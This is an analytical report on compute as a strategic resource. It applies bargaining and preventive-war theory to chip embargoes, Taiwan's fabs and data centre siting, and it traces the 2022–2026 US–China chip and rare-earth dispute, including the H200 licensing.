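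Compute differs most from territory in what an army gains by seizing it. An army can hold a captured valley for generations, but the machines in a captured data centre need power, software and spare parts, and their makers can refuse to send any more. The army also gains none of the capacity that the other side rents abroad. Destroying a data centre is much easier than using it after a battle, so an attacker would more often hope to deny compute to an enemy than to gain it.

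### How a frozen stock falls behind

Suppose that the leading clusters of AI chips become 2.5 times as powerful each year, which means that they double about every nine months. Another state starts level with the leader, and then its supply stops. Even if none of its chips breaks, its stock as a share of the leader's after *t* years will be:

share = 1 ÷ 2.5<sup>t</sup>

That gives 40% after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three. Few states would stop adding compute entirely, so the table adds two milder cases. In one, the state's own factories and smugglers increase its stock by half each year. In the other, the seller delivers everything the state wants, but always a year late.

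| Years after the cut-off | No new chips | Stock grows by half each year | Every delivery a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 22% | 40% |

These results depend on how fast the leader's clusters grow. If they grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, a frozen stock would still equal 30% of the leader's after three years.

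The example suggests that a chip embargo works slowly. A state that loses a province suffers most of the loss at once, but at the assumed growth rate, the target of an embargo still has 63% of the leader's compute after six months. The seller gives up revenue from the first day and has to keep the embargo going for years before the gap becomes wide. During that time, the target looks for smugglers, foreign data centres and suppliers of its own.

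The yearly percentages also make the effect on total computing look larger than it is. If the leader grows smoothly, the frozen state will do about 19% as much computing as the leader over all three years, because the two were nearly level at the start.

Ending an embargo does not repair the damage immediately. After a two-year embargo, the target would have to buy more than five times its existing stock to match the leader again. It would also compete with the leader for the output of factories that cannot expand quickly.

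Unlike an embargo, a delay leaves the buyer at 40% for as long as it lasts, while the seller still gets paid. The United States made this kind of compromise when it permitted sales of the older H200 to China. A delay works less well if the buyer can make up for slower chips by ordering more of them, so the seller also has to limit the quantity.

Delaying a single fixed order reduces its size relative to the leader's compute. A shipment equal to 20% of the leader's compute on the day of the order will equal 8% if it arrives a year late and about 3% if it is two years late.

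All these figures compare a state with the leader. If two neighbours both lose their supply, the ratio between their stocks stays the same, so a stock that no longer matters to Washington may still matter a great deal to a neighbour. Some tasks also need only a fixed amount of computing, so a cluster that can run a surveillance system today will be able to run the same system in three years, however far the leader has moved ahead. Sastry and colleagues similarly argue that specialised military AI may be dangerous without much compute, which makes it hard to control by limiting chips.

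### Indivisible objects

Both sides lose something by fighting, so two states should usually be able to find a division that both prefer to war. Suppose an object is worth 100 to each state, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 40 to each (half of 100, minus 10), while an even split would give each 50. That solution is unavailable if the object is indivisible, meaning that the states cannot share it or believe they cannot. A peaceful settlement would then leave one state with nothing, which is worse than 40, so that state might prefer to fight.

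Even then, the state that gets the object could pay 50 to the other, or they could take turns. They could also toss a coin, which is worth 50 to each beforehand, although the loser would have to accept the result. Physical indivisibility is therefore rarely enough to explain a war. Disputes are harder to settle when a government, or its public, refuses to accept payment or a share.

Land often becomes an object of dispute because of what people believe about it. Frederick and colleagues cite several works on the cultural and historical ties that give land its value, including two on indivisible territory, Toft's *The Geography of Ethnic Violence* (2003) and Goddard's *Uncommon Ground* (2006). Korea is an extreme case. Colaresi and colleagues recount that since 1948 each of the two Korean governments has claimed to be the only legitimate Korean state, a status they cannot share even though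 the peninsula is divided between them.

Peru and Ecuador settled a territorial dispute dating from the nineteenth century by separating ownership from use. After a 1995 border war that killed between 500 and 1,500 people, they negotiated a settlement that gave Peru the boundary it wanted and Ecuador access to the Amazon Basin. Colaresi and colleagues think it also helped that Ecuador had fought better than in its defeat of 1941, so its people could accept a compromise without humiliation.

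Compute is much easier to split than territory. A seller can limit the number of chips, their speed, the hours of access or the permitted uses. The United States did this with supercomputers during the Cold War, according to an opinion article excerpted in OODA Loop's *The global chip war could turn into a cloud war*. The United States allowed sales to the Soviet Union only for weather forecasting, not nuclear simulations. The Soviets had to accept permanent foreign monitors and hand over data from the machines for American intelligence to analyse.

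This account is brief, and strict conditions do not prove that the monitors could recognise a forbidden calculation. The same method would also be harder to apply to a modern data centre, which may have tens of thousands of chips and customers in many countries, than to one supercomputer that a few monitors can watch. As Sastry and colleagues point out, an outsider can learn what runs in a data centre only if the owner monitors its users and reports on them, which raises privacy problems.

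First place, however, cannot be divided. If two governments each want more compute than the other, every chip that one gains counts against the other, and an even split satisfies neither. Payment could still help, but a government that believes its security depends on being first may refuse any offer. The same shipment of chips is therefore much harder to divide in a dispute over rank than in one over supply.

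### Objects that change future power

Some disputed objects make the state that holds them stronger in the next dispute. The Golan Heights matter to both Israel and Syria partly for their strategic position, as Hensel and colleagues note, so whoever holds them would start a later war with an advantage. A government that gives up such land may soon face a stronger opponent with a larger demand. It may refuse a concession it would otherwise accept, because the opponent cannot credibly promise not to demand more. This is a commitment problem, and in the worst case it gives the threatened state a reason to attack first.

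The size of each concession matters a lot. If a state can concede a little at a time, each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly and is hardly worth a war. The state can also stop conceding when it sees how the other side behaves. Ceding a mountain pass or a line of heights may shift the balance all at once.

Compute can be sold in small amounts, and the power it gives a buyer relative to the leader fades. Suppose that a sale raises a buyer from 10% to 40% of the leader's compute, and that no more chips follow. After two years the buyer will have about 6%, which is four times what it would have had without the sale but no longer near the leader. The seller keeps its influence because the buyer needs the next shipment too. On these numbers, a single sale of chips is much less dangerous to the seller than losing the Golan Heights would be to Israel.

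The gains from using the chips may outlast the advantage of having them. A year of training produces model weights, which the buyer can keep and copy. Newer models will probably surpass the trained model, but a finished weapon design or a team of experienced engineers loses value more slowly. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compute also affects how fast AI advances, because it determines how quickly researchers can train models and experiment on them. If early access leads to discoveries that speed up later ones, a short advantage could become permanent, and compute would then resemble strategic land.

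That outcome depends on whether the leader can keep its discoveries to itself. Sastry and colleagues stressed that published algorithms and data are hard to control, and that unpublished models can be stolen. Rapid copying would make an early advantage temporary. But Sastry and colleagues also expected leading AI companies to become more secretive about their methods, which would make the advantage last longer. A government that fears a permanent lead will therefore see more danger in a chip sale than one that expects rivals to catch up, even if both accept the same figures on how fast the hardware falls behind.

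### Factories in Taiwan

The contrast between compute and territory is weakest in Taiwan. Although chips can be shipped abroad, the TSMC factories that make nearly all of the most advanced ones cannot be moved, and no other country could replace them quickly. Beijing claims the island as part of China, so the dispute over who governs Taiwan is also a dispute over most of the world's new AI compute.

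Supporters of the "silicon shield" argument believe that these factories help protect Taiwan. China buys Taiwanese chips and would harm its own economy by stopping production. The United States and its allies depend on the most advanced chips and so have a strong reason to defend the island. The factories also rely on Dutch lithography machines, American software and skilled local staff, so an invader would have little hope of running them, and they would lose most of their value in an invasion.

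American export controls may have weakened this argument as it applies to China. A country that already cannot buy the best chips has less to lose if production stops. If the rivalry is over rank, Beijing might even accept a loss that hurt the United States more. If TSMC stopped production, American clusters would almost stop growing, while China could still add weaker chips from its own factories. China would then no longer fall behind at the rate in the earlier example.

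The United States might also have less reason to risk a war over Taiwan if TSMC and its competitors made more of their advanced chips elsewhere. A blockade of the island would then do the United States less harm.

Taiwan has a large population and a strategic location, Beijing considers it part of the homeland, and people on both sides share ties of language and ancestry. It would therefore score highly on the scale that Frederick and colleagues use even if it had no chip factories. Chips are not the origin of the dispute. Taiwan's chip industry might affect when or how China acts, but it does not remove China's claim.

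The absence of a war does not show whether Taiwan's chip industry deters China from invading. American military power, the difficulty of a landing and the risk to China's other trade would make Beijing cautious even if TSMC did not exist.

### Data centre sites and oil fields

Data centres also tie compute to particular places. They need land, a great deal of electricity and cooling, which often uses water. Sastry and colleagues put the cost of a large one at up to several billion dollars and cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. A company cannot move the building or the power connection once they are built, so the host government gains influence it did not have during the negotiations.

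But data centres can be built in many places. Hwang explains that transmission delays matter when a system has to respond at once, as in high-speed navigation, but much less during training. A company that trains models can therefore look for power far from its customers. If one host demands too much, the company can build its next data centre elsewhere, whereas Ecuador had no alternative to the Amazon.

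In the twentieth century, American and British firms signed concession agreements with Middle Eastern governments that gave the firms exclusive rights to land. Yew and colleagues compare these agreements with the "sovereign AI" that companies now sell to governments, meaning data centres and models that are supposed to make a country more independent. In both cases a foreign company controls something the host considers vital to its future. But an oil state is in a stronger position than a state buying sovereign AI, because companies have to go where the oil is.

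The main difference is that oil companies came to buy something the host already had, while AI companies bring the chips and models with them. When oil producers took control of their fields and coordinated production in the early 1970s, Western governments felt threatened. A country that seized a foreign-owned data centre would have working machines for a while, but it would depend on the same foreign suppliers to replace them. Taiwan and the Netherlands are closer to the oil producers' position, since others need what only they can supply.

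Yew and colleagues are wary of the claim that any country can "grow" its own AI. They note that companies that claim to bring a resource may also be extracting one, and they recommend tracing where a country's data goes and measuring how much technology its people acquire. The comparison with oil is useful to a host government mainly as a warning about contracts.

Oil is also more like land than compute is in the kind of conflict it may cause. *Natural Resources and Territorial Conflict* argues that territorial claims become more hostile when the land holds something non-renewable or of direct military use, because one side's gain is then likely to be the other's loss. Oil has both features. Compute has military uses, but factories can make more of it, so a state that fails to get this year's chips may still get next year's.

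States can also prepare for an oil embargo by filling storage tanks, and the fuel will be as useful in three years as it is today. A stockpile of chips would keep existing services running through an embargo, but its owner would fall behind a rival that was still buying newer chips.

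## Theories of bargaining between unequal states

A country that controls the supply of chips can hurt one that needs them, but it is less clear whether it can make that country change its policy. Economists and political scientists have disagreed since the 1940s about how much influence a one-sided trade relationship gives the less dependent country, though they mostly had oil, food and manufactured goods in mind.

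### How dependence becomes leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which discussed Nazi Germany's trade with Eastern Europe. Both sides gain from trade, but the smaller one usually loses more if it stops. If a country with an output of 1,000 trades 10 with a country whose output is 100, the trade is worth 1% of the larger economy and 10% of the smaller. The larger country can threaten to stop trading, and the smaller may make concessions to prevent that. Such dependence can develop without anyone planning it, as Hirschman explains in a passage quoted in Wagner's *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988). Germany turned to its south-eastern neighbours before Hitler took power, because it was in debt, had a weak currency and found partners in the same position.

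Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a state uses trade to build up stocks and moves its business to reliable partners, so that others have less influence over it. In an article on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen sees the same effect today in countries that stockpile rare earths and try to make their own semiconductors.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye examined the effects of unequal dependence between two states. According to Farrell and Newman's summary of this work in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), a state is open to pressure if it relies on another for a good and has no other supplier. By that test, Huawei's chips matter even though they are weaker than Nvidia's, because they limit what China loses when the United States refuses to sell it chips.

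Wagner objected that dependence alone gives no political influence, because the terms of trade may already reflect it. If a batch of chips costs the seller 20 to supply and is worth 100 to the buyer, they can agree on any price in between. At a price of 95, the buyer gains only 5, so it will not make a concession that costs it more than 5 to keep the chips coming. At a price of 40, the buyer gains 60 and would concede much more, but a seller with that much bargaining power could have raised the price instead.

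Wagner argued that a seller gets political influence only if both sides do better by trading goods for a political concession than by bargaining over money alone. Suppose the seller wants the buyer to promise not to pass the chips on to a third country. If the promise would leave the buyer 10 worse off and the seller 30 better off, the seller can cut its price by 20 and both gain 10 overall. If the figures were reversed, the seller should ask for money instead. Neither result depends on which side needs the trade more. Wagner also concluded that a large state that sets its tariffs to get the most it can out of trade has no leverage left for political demands.

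The chip trade complicates this, because Nvidia sets the price while the American government decides on the licence. Nvidia's profit from a foreign buyer reduces what the buyer would lose if Washington refused a licence, but the buyer's government may value the chips far more than the company buying them does. Wagner warned that market power can understate a supplier's bargaining power when supplies are interrupted, especially if someone rations the scarce good. American officials ration chips, so his objection probably applies less to chips than to ordinary goods. It still suggests that a supplier which has dominated the market for years cannot expect new concessions from its dominance alone, and must either make a new threat or ask for something it values more than the buyer does.

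### Chokepoints and the conditions for using them

Hirschman and Wagner looked mainly at pairs of states, while Farrell and Newman look at the whole network through which money, information or goods pass. Networks often grow around a few hubs because newcomers prefer to connect where many others are already connected. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks, had about 500 member firms in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Banks built it to make messages cheaper and safer, but governments could also use it against each other.

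A state with authority over a network hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the resulting power as a bargaining advantage over others "in a contained system". Containment matters because a target that can leave the network has much less to fear.

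Their argument applies only when several conditions hold at once. There must be only a few hubs, and they must be hard to bypass. The state must have legal or physical authority over them, as well as laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies involved. If the hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to cooperate. The European Union had SWIFT on its own territory but could rarely use it, because its financial regulation was fragmented. On the internet, the American government gathered enormous amounts of information from companies at home, but it had no institutions for making them cut foreigners off.

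The chip supply chain meets most of these conditions. TSMC and ASML are hubs that buyers cannot easily avoid, and the United States claims jurisdiction over much of their output through the foreign direct product rule and has an agency to enforce it. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access partly resembles a panopticon, because exporters must find out who uses a foreign data centre. However, Farrell and Newman studied payment messages and the internet, and mentioned supply chains only in passing. Unlike a bank cut off from SWIFT, which loses the service at once, a company cut off from Nvidia keeps the chips it has.

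Farrell and Newman also expect a state that uses this power too freely to lose it, because its targets look for ways around the hub. Farrell and Newman report that China reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips after the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers. Keohane and Nye thought that such inequalities would shrink as other hubs appeared, but Farrell and Newman think they last, at least for some years, until a state is worse off staying in the network than leaving it. For chips, the disagreement is largely about how soon China can replace what it cannot buy.

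Farrell and Newman see allies as the greater danger to American leverage because allies control hubs of their own or could build them. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, see the same weakness in CoCom, the Western group that restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Its controls grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies.

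### Why the weaker side may refuse

A threat that works on a friendly state can fail against a rival. Suppose a supplier demands a concession that would do the target 20 units of harm, and threatens an embargo that would do 30. A friendly state gives in. A rival expects more disputes and fears that giving in will weaken its position in them or invite further threats. If it puts that later harm at 15, the total harm from conceding is 35, and it prefers the embargo.

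The supplier is also more willing to threaten a rival, because it has less goodwill to lose and may welcome harm to the rival. Governments may therefore impose sanctions most readily on the states least likely to yield. But sanctions can achieve something even if the target concedes nothing, for example if the United States restricts chips mainly to slow China's military development.

The weaker state may also care more about the outcome, and a state that cares enough will accept losses that its stronger opponent would not. In the Vietnam War, North Vietnam was fighting for control of its own country, while the United States could withdraw its troops without endangering its survival, and did so in 1973.

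To apply this argument, an analyst needs evidence of each side's stakes from before the outcome, such as what it spent or which offers it turned down. Otherwise it is easy to conclude that whoever won must have cared more. In chip disputes, unequal interest could favour either side. Malaysia's government may care more than Washington does about investment in Johor, but Washington may care more about whether chips in Johor serve Chinese customers. The United States and China both treat chips as a matter of national security, so it is hard to say which would hold out longer.

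Unequal states also differ in how closely they watch each other. A small state may have one relationship that matters more than all the others, while its powerful partner has dozens to manage. Officials in the small state study every statement from the large one and can find hostility in a detail that its officials never considered, and the large state may not notice the damage. When the Biden administration left Poland off its list of favoured partners for chips, people in Warsaw could take that as a judgement on the alliance whether or not Washington meant it as one. Close attention also has advantages for the small state, which may know the rules better, spot an exemption early and send its best negotiators to a meeting that the other side has left to junior staff.

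### Expectations of trade and Japan in 1941

A weaker state can also attack. Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) argues that whether it does depends less on how much the two states trade now than on how much they expect to trade in future. A dependent state that expects to keep trading has good reason to stay at peace. If it expects the other side to cut it off, it may fight while it is still strong enough. Expectations can also worsen when each side sees the other's efforts to reduce its dependence as preparation for conflict, and responds by reducing its own.

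Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis or war among great powers between 1790 and 1991 and judged that 86.7% of the cases supported his theory (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*). Benjamin Fordham, the most critical of the roundtable's reviewers, objects that the list leaves out pairs of states that stayed at peace, such as the United States and Britain after 1896. If trade helped keep them at peace, Copeland's method would miss it. Fordham also found no clear rule for what counts as a great power. China qualifies for its conflict with Japan in the 1930s but not for the Korean War.

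Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue in *An Economic Theory of War* that work such as Copeland's does not explain how expectations of trade follow from objective features of the international system. Without such an explanation, analysts may be tempted to infer a government's fears from the fact that it went to war.

Statistical studies of trade and war do not settle the matter. *Economic Interdependence* covers 1870 to 1938 and counts each pair of states once a year, for 14,341 observations. Closer economic ties made militarised disputes more likely but had no detectable effect on wars, although the data included only 14 wars, too few to rule out a moderate effect. *Desperate Measures* (2020) reports that most modern work finds trade between two states modestly discourages war between them, but that scholars dispute this, partly because enemies often go on trading. Both results concern trade in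 general rather than one vital good, and neither tests the role of leaders' expectations.

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is the best-known case of a state going to war after losing its supplies. According to Defense Media Network's *The “Noose Around Japan’s Neck”*, the United States had provided about 80% of Japan's oil imports. It ended a commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940. On 26 July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, it froze Japanese assets in American banks, which in effect stopped the oil. An article in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser says Japan expected its fuel oil to run out in two years. To get the trade back, Japan would have had to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw its forces from China and Indochina.

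If the two-year forecast was right, Japan used nearly a fifth of its fuel oil between the freeze and its attack a little over four months later. Its navy could not fight without fuel, so the freeze gave Japanese leaders who thought war likely a strong reason not to delay.

Historians disagree about how far the embargo caused the war. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate, part of an American policy dating from the years after the First World War. Jeffrey Record, cited in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, thinks the economic pressure makes sense only as a way to weaken Japan before an inevitable war. If he is right, the embargo affected when Japan attacked more than whether it would. Fordham adds that political assassinations had helped put uncompromising men in charge in Tokyo. Many of them expected to lose, but they would not give up Japan's status as a great power. Other leaders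 might have accepted the American terms.

The investor Ray Dalio applied the case to AI in October 2023, when he told Bloomberg TV that "chips is like oil back then" (Fortune, 2023). ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, an interview with the historian Michael Barnhart, points to further parallels. Japan wanted to be self-reliant, American agencies fought over how to run export controls, and the two governments misread each other.

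The comparison between the oil embargo on Japan and the chip restrictions on China is weakest on what happens after supplies stop. Japan would run out of fuel, but China can keep using the chips it already has. Japan could also hope to capture and use oil fields in the Dutch East Indies, whereas China could not expect to do the same with TSMC's factories. The embargo on Japan was close to total, while China still has several sources of chips. China can also retaliate by withholding minerals, and Japan had no comparable leverage over the United States.

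However, Copeland's argument depends on what leaders expect, and a government can be alarmed before it runs short of anything. If leaders in Beijing came to believe that AI would soon decide who wins wars, and that the United States would tighten its controls until they had no access, they would have some of the motives of Japan's leaders. They would still need a way to improve their position by using force.

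### The commitment problem of a state that is falling behind

The commitment problem that makes land such as the Golan Heights hard to concede can also arise when one state grows faster than another. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains that the declining state may fight while it still has a good chance of winning, because the growing state cannot bind itself to be generous later.

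Powell showed that this happens when one side's power grows by more, in a single period, than the two sides together save by not fighting. In his example of preventive war, if both states care a great deal about the future, the declining state fights when

shift in power × (1 − share of the good that war destroys) > share that war destroys

The other side's chance of winning has to rise by more than 11 percentage points at once if war would destroy 10% of the good, and by more than 25 points if war would destroy 20%.

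A simplified version shows the choice facing a state that is falling behind. In every period, two states divide a good worth 1. If the declining state fights now, it can expect a lasting share *p*, minus its losses from fighting, *c*. If it waits, its share from fighting will fall by *s*. It gives weight *d* to the future and 1 − *d* to the present.

Fighting now is worth *p* − *c*. To prevent it, the leader can offer at most the whole of today's good, which is worth 1 − *d*. From the next period on, the leader need only offer what the declining state could then get by fighting, which is *p* − *s* − *c*. The leader can promise more, but nothing forces it to keep its word. The declining state therefore acts now if

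*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*p* − *s* − *c*)

If *p* = 0.3, *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.9, acting is worth 0.20. If the state's share is about to fall by 0.10, waiting is worth 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.19, so it acts. If the fall is only 0.08, waiting is worth 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.208, so it waits. The two choices are equally good when the fall is about 0.089.

If the state is weaker, with *p* = 0.15, acting is worth only 0.05, and the leader can offer 0.10 today. The later share cannot go below zero, because the state can always give in rather than fight at a loss. So no fall in power, however large, makes acting better than accepting the offer.

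The next table varies the numbers. The last column gives the fall in *p* above which the state acts.

| *p* | *c* | *d* | Value of acting now | Most the leader can offer today | Fall that makes acting pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.089 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | None |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | None |
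| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.029 |
| 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.097 |

If the losses from conflict and the two sides' patience stay the same, the danger is greatest when the sides are fairly close in power. A state that could win half of the disputed good has a lot to lose by waiting, while one that could win very little would accept a small concession. On this reasoning, a challenger such as China has more reason to act early than a dependent state such as Malaysia, provided that China expects to fall behind.

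But a very weak state is not always safe to ignore. If it cares enough about the future, today's offer looks small to it, and even a slight decline makes acting worthwhile. Acting can also be worthwhile if the state can do so with small losses, as the last row shows. Drones or a cyberattack might bring Iran far smaller losses than a war would, and some strategists propose deterring a rival's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Such an attack may only delay the other side, though, whereas in this model *p* is a share that the state wins and keeps.

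The results also depend on who gains from peace. In the formula above, the leader takes everything the two sides gain by not fighting later, whereas in Powell's version the declining state does. If the leader would also lose 0.1 from war, the declining state in the first example would get 0.2 more in every later period, and it would act only if its share fell by more than 0.289, which is nearly all of its 0.30. A leader can thus remove most of the danger by sharing the benefits of peace in a way it cannot easily undo.

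James Fearon proved, as Powell recounts, that two states bargaining over land never fight if power shifts smoothly with each concession. War becomes certain only if power jumps suddenly, and the jump has to be large when war destroys part of what is in dispute. Steady growth in the leading state's compute looks like the smooth case. An AI system that suddenly gave its owner control of an opponent's military networks would be a jump.

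Nobody knows how to turn a gap in compute into a value for *s*. A state's chance of winning a war also depends on missiles, ships, geography and allies, so a state whose chips fall to 40% of the leader's in a year does not lose 60% of its chance. Its chance might barely change or, if AI proves decisive, fall a great deal. Each government also has to estimate the other's compute, and estimates of smuggled chips alone differ by hundreds of thousands. The model assumes that both sides know every number in it. When they do not, war can also start because one side offers too little.

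Powell describes two further reasons to fight that the formula leaves out. A faction in power may choose war because victory would help it keep power, even if the country would do better with a settlement. A state that can deter its opponent may also choose war because deterrence is too expensive to continue for ever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and whether the country should start a war at the best moment. An endless race to build data centres could put a government in a similar position, although so far companies have paid for much of the construction.

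A leading state can make waiting more attractive to a weaker one by continuing to sell it chips, because the buyer then falls behind more slowly. This works only to the extent that the buyer expects the sales to continue, and in late 2026 the United States and China had each suspended some of their restrictions only until January 2027.

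## The record of the dispute between the United States and China

The suspensions that expire in January 2027 followed four years in which each government repeatedly cut the other off from something it needed. The order of events shows which threats came before a retreat, but it is weaker evidence of what caused the retreat, because American companies and politicians were also pressing for changes to the same rules.

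### From the first chip controls to the minerals ban

The American rules of 7 October 2022 blocked chips that exceeded both a limit on processing speed and a limit on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed data exchange on its best chips and kept selling them in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the data exchange limit and limited total processing performance and performance density instead, which blocked both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the new limits. In these first rounds, Nvidia's engineers did more to weaken the rules than the Chinese government did.

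China had little in the chip trade to withhold. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and in 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium, germanium and graphite. Requiring licences let China slow trade and warn buyers without banning sales. The warning did not deter BIS, which tightened its chip rules less than three months after the gallium and germanium requirement took effect.

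China's next step was harsher. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, the Chinese commerce ministry published a notice banning mineral exports to the United States. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) describes its two clauses. One bars exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to American military users or for military purposes. The other generally prohibits exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and imposes stricter checks on buyers of graphite. China has since suspended only the general prohibition and the graphite checks.

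The ban came one day after the American rule, which is strong evidence that the rule set it off and suggests that the ministry had the notice ready. The ban won no visible concession from the Biden administration, which was about to leave office. The administration kept its controls and six weeks later announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to most of the world.

### Rare earths, the H20 and the truce in Busan

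Rare earths are metals used in products such as the strong magnets in electric motors and guided missiles. In April 2025, China imposed export controls on seven of them. VOA reports that this followed Trump's announcement of tariffs on imports from around the world, so they were not a response to chip controls. In the same month, however, the United States began to require licences for the H20, the best AI chip that Nvidia could still sell in China. Both measures became part of the same negotiations.

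American factories ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May. Late that month Washington retaliated by restricting sales of chip design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after talks in London at which Beijing agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. In mid-July Nvidia announced that it would get licences to sell its H20 chip in China. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the administration had made the H20 part of its deal on magnets. This is the clearest case of Washington relaxing a chip control under pressure over mineral supplies, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also met Trump shortly before to argue for the sales.

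China had regained access to Nvidia's H20 chip, but at the end of July its internet regulator questioned the company about security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it.

The two governments clashed again that autumn. In late September BIS extended its Entity List to subsidiaries of listed firms. On 9 October China broadened its rare-earth controls and claimed authority over some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does over foreign-made chips. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. After he and Xi met in Busan on 30 October, China suspended its October controls for a year. In November it also suspended the general part of its minerals ban. The United States suspended the rule on subsidiaries for a year and lowered a tariff.

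The matching terms suggest a direct exchange. The exchange was limited, because the American rule was only a month old, the main limits on chips stayed in place, and China kept its licence requirement for the seven rare earths. The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. That judgement fits the tariffs better than the chips, where China had so far gained only access to the H20 and a pause in the rule on subsidiaries.

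### Why minerals act faster than chips

Three years of chip controls had not made Beijing retreat in the same way, partly because a data centre can keep running on the chips it has for years after the last delivery. A factory, by contrast, uses up its magnets or gallium, and its production line stops when the stock runs out.

China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium and most of its natural graphite, and it refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. Other countries also mine rare earths but have long sent much of their ore to China for refining. These shares are a poor guide to how soon a cut-off would hurt, because buyers can stockpile. The world produces only several hundred tonnes of gallium a year, so a manufacturer that had bought in time could keep years of supply in one warehouse.

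Suppose a factory has just over three months' supply of a mineral. If shipments are cut off, it needs two years to find other suppliers for half of what it uses, and three years for all of it. The table compares this invented case with the state in the earlier example, which gets no new chips while the leader's clusters grow by a factor of 2.5 each year.

| Time since the cut-off | Factory's output | State's compute as a share of the leader's |
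|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 93% |
| 3 months | 100% | 80% |
| 6 months | None | 63% |
| 1 year | None | 40% |
| 2 years | 50% | 16% |
| 3 years | 100% | 6% |

The columns measure different things, since the factory loses output and the state only falls behind a rival. But they show why an American president may have to respond to a minerals cut-off within weeks, while a Chinese leader can endure a chip embargo for years and hope Huawei catches up.

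The minerals threat also weakens as buyers find other sources, which gives Beijing a reason to use it sparingly. A truce gives both sides time to replace what they buy from each other, and the side that does so first will be less vulnerable when the truce ends. In November 2026 Trump was promoting agreements with India, Australia and Japan to reduce their dependence on any one supplier of critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China can use the same months to improve its own chips.

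### The H200 and Beijing's own limits

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so its total processing performance (TPP) is more than six times the H20's.

The BIS rule of January 2026 put the decision into effect. It capped volumes, barred sales to China that would reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips enter the United States for testing before going on to China. The government charges a 25% tariff when they enter, and so earns revenue from sales it restricts on security grounds.

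The US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government then delayed the shipments. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and wanted the companies to run finished models mainly on Chinese processors. The first chips arrived that summer, and most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, according to a headline in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

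By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people whom Reuters quotes in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. If the figure of 600,000 is right, the stockpile equals an eighth of all the compute available to China by the Institute for Progress's total for 2026, or a fifth by ChinaTalk's lower total from April. Leaving so many chips in storage suggests that the Chinese government is not desperate for them.

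Nvidia's accounts are consistent with small deliveries. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would pay for 80,000 chips, about 13% of the number reported in Hong Kong. Some of the revenue may have come from other Hopper products, and Nvidia may have recorded some sales in earlier quarters.

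Chinese companies wanted far more Nvidia chips than their government let in. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, three times as much as a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules permit, for over $35 billion. Beijing was restricting its own firms to reduce reliance on American technology in the longer term. As long as it does so, the United States can get few concessions from it by offering H200s.

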